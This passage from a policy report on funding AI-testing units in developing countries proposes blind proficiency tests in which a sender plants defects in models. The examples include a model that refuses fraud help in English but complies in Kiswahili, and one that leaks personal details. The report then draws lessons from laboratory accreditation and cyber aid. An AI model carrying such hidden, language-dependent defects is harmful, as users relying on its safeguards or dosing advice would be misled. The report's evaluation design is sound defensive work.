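A sender prepares 20 models and plants a defect in ten of them. One gives the wrong dose of a common children's medicine. Another refuses to help with fraud in English but agrees in Kiswahili, and a third reveals personal details from earlier conversations. The sender also retrains the other ten in harmless ways, so that the testers can't find the defective ones just by checking which models differ from the public versions. The testers know what each model is supposed to do but not how many are defective. They get credit for finding a defective model only if they say what the defect is.

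Suppose the unit finds eight of the ten defects and wrongly reports a fault in two of the ten sound models.

- Detection rate: 8 ÷ 10 = 80 per cent
- False-alarm rate: 2 ÷ 10 = 20 per cent

Both numbers matter, since a unit could detect every defect by flagging all 20 models as defective. False alarms matter even more in ordinary work, where serious faults are rarer than in the test. If ten of 200 products had such a fault, this unit would catch eight but also raise 38 false alarms among the 190 sound ones. Only eight of its 46 warnings would be right, and ministries might soon start ignoring them.

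Eight out of ten is only a rough estimate of the share of such defects the unit catches. A unit that catches half of them would still find eight or more out of ten about one time in 18, and one that catches 95 per cent would find eight or fewer about one time in 12. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 44 to 97 per cent for detection and from 3 to 56 per cent for false alarms.

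| Defects found | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 44–97% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56–94% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 66–90% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71–87% |

The small test is still useful. A team picking ten of the 20 models at random would catch eight or more of the defective ones only about once in 87 attempts, so this unit is almost certainly not guessing. But a donor shouldn't rank it above a unit that found seven, or cut a unit's grant for finding six. The list of missed defects will often be more useful than the score. If both of the defects this unit missed were in the local language, it knows to work on testing in that language.

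### Two years after the grant ends

The unit should take the test before the programme starts, when it ends, and two years after the last payment. Projects seldom have money left for the last test, so the donor should set aside the money for it at the start, in an account that the project's managers can't draw on.

The sender would need 20 new models for each round, because the testers will remember the old ones and the technology will have changed. The new set may be harder, so an experienced institute could take the same tests for comparison. If the institute found nine defects in the earlier round and only six in the later one, a fall in the new unit's score might be due to harder models rather than a decline in the unit's ability.

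Suppose the unit found eight of ten defects when the grant ended and five of ten two years later. This drop may not mean the unit got worse. If its true detection rate had been 65 per cent both times, chance alone would produce a fall of at least three about one time in eight. The donor should therefore also find out whether the engineers are still there, whether they have money to run tests, and when they last tested a real product. If the unit has closed, its result should be recorded as zero out of ten, because leaving it out as "no data" would make the whole programme look better than it was.

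### Senders, costs and cheating

The funder shouldn't send the models, because it wants its programme to succeed. The institute that trained the unit has a similar interest, and might test only what it taught. The International Network of safety institutes has the technical skill and has experience with joint AI testing, but most developing countries aren't members. A regional standards body or university could run the scheme with the Network's help. Midwives, translators and lawyers from the countries taking part should design some of the defects.

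Preparing 20 models might take 60 working days, or $30,000 at $500 a day. If ten countries shared the set, each would pay $3,000. A unit that spent two days on each model would use 40 days of an engineer's time, or about $6,000 at the $36,000 salary in the earlier example of a 15-person unit. Adding $1,000 for processors brings the total to $10,000, a little over 1 per cent of that unit's yearly budget. Versions in local languages would cost more. Forty days is a lot for a unit of three people, so the sender could spread the models over the year.

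People will try to do well on any test that affects their funding. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes how laboratories give test samples special treatment. Some analyse a test sample several times and report the average, though they would analyse a real sample only once. According to anecdotal reports, some stop their other work and recalibrate their instruments before testing. An AI evaluation unit could put its best engineer on the test for a month, quietly ask a friend at a larger institute for help, or prepare only for the usual planted defects.

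Keeping the defects secret would help. According to UK AISI, Canada's safety institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their methods but hold back some sensitive material, partly so that it doesn't leak into models' training data. A sender could likewise publish how it scores the test without revealing the next set of defects. It could also keep individual scores out of funding decisions for the first few rounds, when units have the most to learn from their mistakes.

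The best protection is to hide the test altogether. Forensic laboratories have the same difficulty, and tests that analysts recognise may exaggerate their accuracy, according to *Blind testing in firearms*. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a laboratory in Houston slips mock cases into its normal work in fields such as toxicology, firearms and fingerprints.

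A health ministry could do this by sending its testing unit a chatbot with a planted defect and presenting it as a planned purchase. One senior official would have to know about the test, to make sure that no patient ever used the chatbot. Two such tests a year would be too few to give a good estimate of the unit's detection rate, but they would show whether the ministry acts on the unit's findings, which the open test can't. If the engineers found the defect and the purchase went ahead anyway, the ministry would know that better testing wasn't what it needed most.

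## Whether lessons from older aid fields apply to AI testing

Most of the evidence on building capacity comes from finance ministries, civil service offices, clinics and factories, so it is fair to question whether it applies to AI testing. Its relevance varies by task, because some testing tasks are almost clerical while others are closer to teaching or medicine.

### Sorting tasks by judgement and number of transactions

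Pritchett and Woolcock (2004), in *Solutions When the Solution is the Problem*, sort public tasks by two features. The first is how much judgement a task needs, which is a lot if no rulebook could fully specify the right decision and a supervisor would struggle to tell afterwards whether someone had made it. The second is how many separate transactions the task involves, usually face to face. A small committee can draw up a month's menu for school lunches in one meeting, but serving the lunches takes cooks and cleaners every day.

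They call a task a policy if it needs much judgement but few transactions, such as setting interest rates, which "10 smart people" can do. A programme, such as vaccinating children, has many transactions that need little judgement, so thousands of staff can follow much the same script. A procedure needs little of either. A practice, such as treating patients or teaching a class, needs a lot of both. Practices cause governments and donors the most trouble because each case is different, so head office can't script the work.

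Most sectors contain several kinds of task. In a central bank, monetary policy is a policy, clearing payments is a programme and regulating banks is a practice. Auditing AI systems is more like regulating banks than setting interest rates, so the comparison that supporters of technical assistance like to make between a new AI testing unit and a new central bank holds only in part. A few foreign advisers can help a central bank set interest rates, but they can't regulate its banks for it.

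Pritchett and Woolcock wrote about services such as schools and irrigation, so placing the six AI evaluation tasks in their scheme is a matter of judgement.

| Task | Judgement | Transactions | Kind | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running standard benchmarks | Low, once someone has chosen the test | Few, since software asks the questions | Procedure | A standard package |
| Adapting tests to local languages | High | Many, with annotators and translators | Practice | Local people, using a borrowed format |
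| Adversarial testing | High | Few | Policy | A few expert teams that share results |
| Auditing systems in use | High | Many | Practice | Local teams |
| Tracking incidents | Low to collect reports, high to investigate them | Many | Programme, then practice | A standard form and local investigators |
| Acting on results | High | Few to write rules, many to enforce them | Policy, then practice | Borrowed clauses and local enforcement |

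A donor can send benchmark software, logging rules and a blank incident form almost anywhere, but the recipient needs a competent engineer to use them. Adversarial testing is well suited to sharing between countries because a few specialists can test a model once for everyone, although attacks in Kiswahili have to come from people who speak it.

Audits, investigations and enforcement are much harder to import. Pritchett and colleagues wrote that in services like health and education, "much of the wheel must be reinvented, each and every time". They also thought large development agencies prefer problems with a universal technical answer, which may be one reason so many AI programmes start with processors and courses.

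There are two reasons to be more hopeful about AI audits than about schools. First, a government might need 20 audits a year, whereas its teachers give thousands of lessons a day. Pritchett and Woolcock note that in private business, work of this kind usually stays in small organisations such as law firms and doctors' practices, and a small organisation is all that most countries need for AI testing. Second, testers' judgement is easier to check than teachers', because someone can plant a fault and see whether the testers find it.

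Pritchett and Woolcock also write that when large organisations discover a practice that works, they look for other examples and turn them into a handbook and a training manual. A handbook on auditing hiring software would be useful in the way one teacher's tips are useful to another, but a country with only the handbook would still be unable to audit anything.

### Bringing African laboratories up to an international standard

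Medical laboratories are a closer precedent for AI testing than ministries are. Like AI testers, laboratories produce results that other people act on, and outsiders can often check those results against a known answer.

A 2009 survey found 340 accredited laboratories in sub-Saharan Africa. Only 28 were outside South Africa, and nearly all of those were private, semi-public or donor-supported research facilities, according to *A comprehensive review of the SLMTA literature part 2*. A laboratory is accredited when an outside body confirms that it meets an international standard, usually ISO 15189. Also in 2009, the American government's AIDS programme and the World Health Organization launched Strengthening Laboratory Management Toward Accreditation (SLMTA) to help more laboratories become accredited. A related scheme, SLIPTA, audits laboratories against a checklist and awards up to five stars.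 A laboratory needs a score of 55 per cent for one star and 95 per cent for five.

SLMTA avoids the main faults of the short courses that World Bank evaluators criticised. An auditor first scores the laboratory to find out what is wrong. Its managers then attend three workshops, usually over 12 to 18 months. After each workshop they fix something in their own laboratory, with visits from a supervisor or mentor. At the end, an auditor scores the laboratory again.

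Yao and Luman (2014), in *Evidence from 617 laboratories in 47 countries for SLMTA-driven improvement*, reported the first four years of results. Among the 302 laboratories that had finished, the average score rose from 39 to 64 per cent, and the share with no stars fell from 85 to 30 per cent. Ninety-two laboratories had another audit, typically 11 months later, and 62 per cent of these had improved further. The study had no comparison group. The laboratories that started lowest gained most, and some of that gain would probably have happened by chance. Yao and Luman worked for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had helped to create the programme.

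Few laboratories went on to earn accreditation. Six had done so by September 2014, a median of 31.5 months after joining. By December 2017, SLMTA had trained 5,049 people, but only 54 of its 1,150 laboratories had accreditation, according to Nkengasong, Yao and Onyebujoh in *Laboratory medicine in low-income and middle-income countries*. Some had joined too recently to have had a fair chance. Even so, the programme would have looked much more successful to a donor who counted trainees than to one who counted accredited laboratories.

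Later figures are better. *Examining 7 years of implementing quality management systems in medical laboratories* (Odhiambo, van der Puije and colleagues, 2023) reports that 113 of the 475 African laboratories in SLIPTA were accredited by 2020. The groups in the table overlap, so the rows can't be added together.

| Group | Laboratories | Improvement | Accredited |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLMTA worldwide, 2010–13 | 617 | Average score up 25 points among the 302 that finished | 6, by September 2014 |
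| SLMTA worldwide, to 2017 | 1,150 | – | 54 (5%) |
| SLIPTA in Africa, to 2020 | 475 | 154 reached at least four stars | 113 (24%) |
| SLMTA in Tanzania, to 2023 | 138 | 81 reached at least three stars | 50 (36%) |

The region as a whole had 668 accredited laboratories by 2020, 75 per cent more than in 2013. Odhiambo and colleagues counted 113 accredited laboratories in SLIPTA and 178 in SLMTA, so more than half of the 668 were in neither scheme. *Implementing laboratory quality management systems in Ghana* (Kploanyi, Dowdy and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless seems to credit the two schemes with all of them. Three-quarters of the laboratories were in South Africa and Kenya, which both have national accreditation bodies. A local body that can inspect and certify may matter as much as training, although richer countries are also more likely to have one.

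Ghana adopted SLMTA in 2009 and enrolled 15 laboratories over the next few years. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers for the Ghanaian study audited 45 randomly chosen health facilities, including small ones where nurses and midwives do the tests, and the country's four public health laboratories. The median score was 50 per cent, too low for a single star. Ghana has more than 800 clinical laboratories, but only five in the public sector had ISO 15189 accreditation. A programme can produce some excellent laboratories without much changing the ones most patients use.

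### How Tanzania changed the package

Tanzania's experience is the most useful for deciding what to standardise. The country used the international version of SLMTA from 2010 to 2018, and only three of the 17 laboratories that got far enough to seek accreditation in that period earned it. The ministry then changed the programme, and 47 of 64 succeeded in the next five years, as Torokaa, Massambu and colleagues (2026) report in *Strengthening laboratory management towards accreditation in Tanzania*.

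The ministry's review had found that laboratories struggled to work out the root cause of a mistake, correct it, audit themselves, and check that a test method worked. The new version began with three weeks of intensive training in these skills. It also gave laboratories templates for their manuals and forms, which they could adapt, and was shorter, at nine months. Hospitals could apply to join, because managers of laboratories that the ministry had chosen had shown little interest.

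The local version standardised its paperwork more than the original did and spent more time on the skills that need judgement. This is close to the approach implied by Pritchett and Woolcock's scheme. A donor could do the same in AI testing by supplying the templates and spending the workshops on why a test went wrong.

But the comparison isn't a fair test of the changes. Hospitals that applied were probably keener or better equipped, as Torokaa and colleagues acknowledge. Tanzania also had more trained mentors by then, and some laboratories in the new version had already spent years in the old one. A jump from 18 to 73 per cent is large enough that the changes probably helped, but the comparison can't show by how much.

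Accreditation also covers particular tests, not everything a laboratory does. In Tanzania, it was most common in departments that test for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which donor-backed disease programmes kept supplied. Bacteriology and haematology were among the least often accredited. An AI testing unit could likewise become very good at the work its donor pays for while remaining poor at everything else.

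Much of the laboratories' progress depends on outside money. *The need to strengthen laboratory leadership, systems, and networks* (Onywera, Njouom and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapid survey of 30 African countries, half of which couldn't have kept services going for more than three months without that money. The survey is unpublished, but its finding is consistent with what happened after the American aid freeze of January 2025, when several countries reported late reagents and unserviced equipment. South Africa and Uganda, which pay for more of their own laboratories, had fewer interruptions.

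Little is yet known about whether the gains last after a donor leaves. In *The missing middle*, Ebot (2026) points out that few studies follow laboratories after mentoring or donor support ends, and that most cover public or donor-backed laboratories. Ebot has run quality systems for private laboratories in Cameroon and wants more research on them, but evaluators of other aid have also found too little follow-up.

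### Cybersecurity has the right problems but little evidence

Donor-funded cybersecurity is the aid field with working conditions most like those of AI testing. Its technology changes quickly, attackers adapt to defences, and companies everywhere want to hire its specialists. Donors help countries write strategies, train officials and set up teams that respond to attacks.

After years of work, the field of cyber capacity building still hasn't agreed on how to tell whether it succeeds. *Cyber Capacity Building Impact Evaluation* (2024), from GCSCC, an Oxford research centre that studies countries' cybersecurity capacity, reports that the field's members promised at a conference in Accra in November 2023 to measure results better by borrowing methods from international development. GCSCC's preliminary research found no agreement on what counts as cyber capacity building, whom it is for or what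 results to expect, all of which GCSCC lists as obstacles to evaluation. Participants in a workshop described in GCSCC's *Driving impact* added that evaluators had little money and lacked long-term data.

One British programme, for example, taught security skills in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. It achieved almost all of its planned outputs in 2023–24, but its independent monitoring and evaluation had only just begun, according to the UK government's *CSSF Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (23/24)*. A second programme delivered its projects "in full" and produced 11 "change stories", according to the UK government's *CSSF Annual Review (23/24)*, which listed "increasing shared values" on cybersecurity in Central Asia as one achievement. These projects may have done a lot of good, but a finance minister couldn't tell from these results whether a partner country had become harder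 to attack. Reviewers had anticipated this problem two years earlier, when the UK government's *Annual Review/Programme Completion Review (21/22)* recommended a closer look at sustainability.

*Lessons Learned* (2020), from the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE), reports that projects to help countries handle cyber incidents tend to work better when they allow a long relationship between the partners, but that funding often favours short-term deliverables. This supports twinning AI testers with established institutes, though the finding rests on practitioners' experience rather than a comparison.

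Some cyber programmes have a sounder design. OCSC, an Australian centre, scores a country's cyber maturity, draws up a plan with its government, works with donors to carry it out, and then scores the country again. AI donors could copy this design and add performance tests before they start spending, while they can still measure a baseline. If they wait as long as the cyber field did, they will know little about what a decade of completed outputs achieved.

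### India's network and Brazil's farms

Developing countries might learn more easily from each other than from rich ones, since they tend to have similar budgets, patchy data and many languages. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is partly based on this hope.

India tried something similar with older technology. Through the Pan-African e-Network Project, it worked with the African Union to link Indian universities and hospitals to institutions in Africa, so that students could take courses and patients could get medical advice remotely. India also offered training, technical help and credit. Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, judge that the partnership strengthened technical ties and had moderate success in transferring technology. They blame its delays and confusion over responsibilities on a top-down structure that made it too bureaucratic.

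They don't report how many students finished courses or how many patients got advice, so "moderate" is hard to check. Still, the complaints are familiar from Northern aid. A donor that is another developing country can also design a project at headquarters.

Brazil's agricultural aid shows that technical advice can also need reworking. From the 1970s, Brazil taught countries including Mozambique, Ghana and Senegal the farming methods that had transformed its own savannah. Yields improved in some regions, but in some places the methods contributed to soil degradation and water shortages. Although Brazil's climate was a closer match than Denmark's, farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia still had to develop versions that used less water.

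For AI testers, the equivalent would be to borrow India's methods but not its test questions. Kenyan evaluators, for example, could copy how the Indian team adapted its bias test without using its questions about caste, which they don't need. Sharma and Munga recommend long-lasting "practice spaces" where officials and engineers from several countries run tests together. They expect unclear responsibilities to do even more damage in AI, because the systems need constant revision.

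### When the tests expire before the institution matures

The most obvious objection to all these precedents is that AI changes faster than the fields they come from. Laboratories could spend 31.5 months working towards accreditation because the standard hardly changed. ISO 15189 had a 2012 edition and then none until 2022, and a malaria slide looks the same at the end of a training course as at the beginning. If an AI testing unit spent that long perfecting a fixed set of benchmarks, it would probably finish with tests for models that few people still used.

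The rapid change in AI models weakens the case for a standard package that a donor delivers once, and for accrediting a unit to run particular tests. It would make more sense to accredit how the unit works, such as whether it checks its automatic graders and repeats tests after an update. Rapid change also strengthens the case for short cycles of trial and correction. Tanzania took eight years to review and repair its laboratory programme, and an AI programme with a similar fault would have missed the chance to test several generations of models properly by then.

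But much of a unit's work doesn't go out of date. Women in labour will describe the same emergencies to next year's chatbot, so a good set of Kiswahili questions stays useful as long as developers haven't trained on it. The same is true of a contract clause that requires a test before every update, a habit of keeping logs, and a midwife who knows whom to call. A donor with only three years of funding should put these first and treat any particular benchmark as disposable. This is a judgement, since AI testing units are too new for anyone to have measured how fast their skills go out of date.

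### Staff who can work for anyone

Every field in this evidence lost trained people to better-paid jobs. The problem is probably worse in AI, because an engineer in Nairobi can often work for a company in California without leaving home, while a laboratory scientist has to be where the samples are. The older warnings about retention therefore apply even more strongly to AI testing, and a donor should expect to train replacements from the start.

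An engineer who stays in the country and works remotely for a foreign employer can still review a test plan one evening a month, while a doctor who has emigrated can't easily help their old hospital. A testing unit could keep a list of former staff and pay them for a few days' work a year. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works, and some employers would forbid it.

The unit can also rely less on engineers. Midwives, procurement officers and lawyers who know local law do much of the work that has to be done locally, and companies abroad are less likely to hire them because they have less use for that knowledge. Training them in AI testing is therefore a safer investment than training another programmer, as long as someone can still do the programming.

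### What AI agents can and can't do for a small unit

AI agents can now do part of that programming. A tester can ask one to connect a benchmark to a new chatbot, write variations on a question, look for bugs in the scoring or sort thousands of log entries. These tasks are mostly the procedures and programme-like work in Pritchett and Woolcock's scheme. A unit that once needed five engineers might manage with two, which weakens the assumption that a country must train a large technical staff before it can begin testing.

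The remaining work is mostly practical. Someone still has to get the hospital's permission, persuade a nurse to describe what went wrong and decide whether a fault is bad enough to stop a purchase. So agents reinforce the lesson that outsiders can't do the local work, even though they make the work outsiders can do much easier.

AI agents also make it easier to fake capacity. An agent can produce a charter, 12 written procedures and a polished audit report in an afternoon, so a donor who pays for documents can get many of them from a team that has little capacity. This makes it more important to measure performance, for example by planting defects and checking whether the team finds them. The team should be tested together with its agents, since that is how it will work.

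Staff may also learn less if an agent does the routine work from the first day, because junior testers usually develop judgement by doing that work and having someone correct their mistakes. The unit may then have nobody who can tell when the agent is wrong. This matters most in local languages, since automatic graders did badly in Kiswahili in the joint exercise on agents. Newer graders may be better, but the unit needs people who can check. It could have each new tester run one complete evaluation by hand, which would take a few weeks.

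Finally, using AI agents makes a testing unit dependent in a new way on the companies that supply them. Most of the best agents come from companies whose models the unit might have to test, and a supplier can raise its price or cut off access. A unit should be able to switch to another supplier or to an open-weight model, and should never rely on a company's agent alone to judge that company's product. All of these points are inferences from how such units work, because no study seems to have compared testing units in poorer countries with and without agents.

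### Cheaper AI and the number of systems to test

The price of using AI is also falling at a rate that no older aid field has had to plan for. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

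Stanford paid $38,001 in fees to use closed models in its HELM exercise. If those fees fell at the average rate Epoch AI found, the same amount of testing on equally capable models would cost about $2,900 after one year and $225 after two. Running costs have ruined many aid projects, but falling prices may largely remove that problem for this part of the budget. A donor who bought five years of computing in advance would probably waste much of the money.

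A 13-fold fall in computing costs saves testers less than it suggests, because they usually want to examine the newest models, which cost more, and because agents take many steps to do one task. It also doesn't lower the cost of staff such as translators and midwives. In a unit that spends $100,000 on computing and $300,000 on people, it would cut the total only from $400,000 to about $308,000.

Cheaper AI also gives the unit more to test. Clinics across a district that couldn't afford a chatbot last year can buy one this year. If the number of systems doubles while the cost of a query falls by 90%, the unit can easily pay for the queries but needs twice as many people to judge whether the answers are safe. It might cope by testing only the systems that can do the most harm, or by persuading ministries to share a few products instead of each buying its own. Both would need somebody with authority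 over purchases, and arranging that is still as slow and political as it was for electricity regulators and budget offices in earlier decades.
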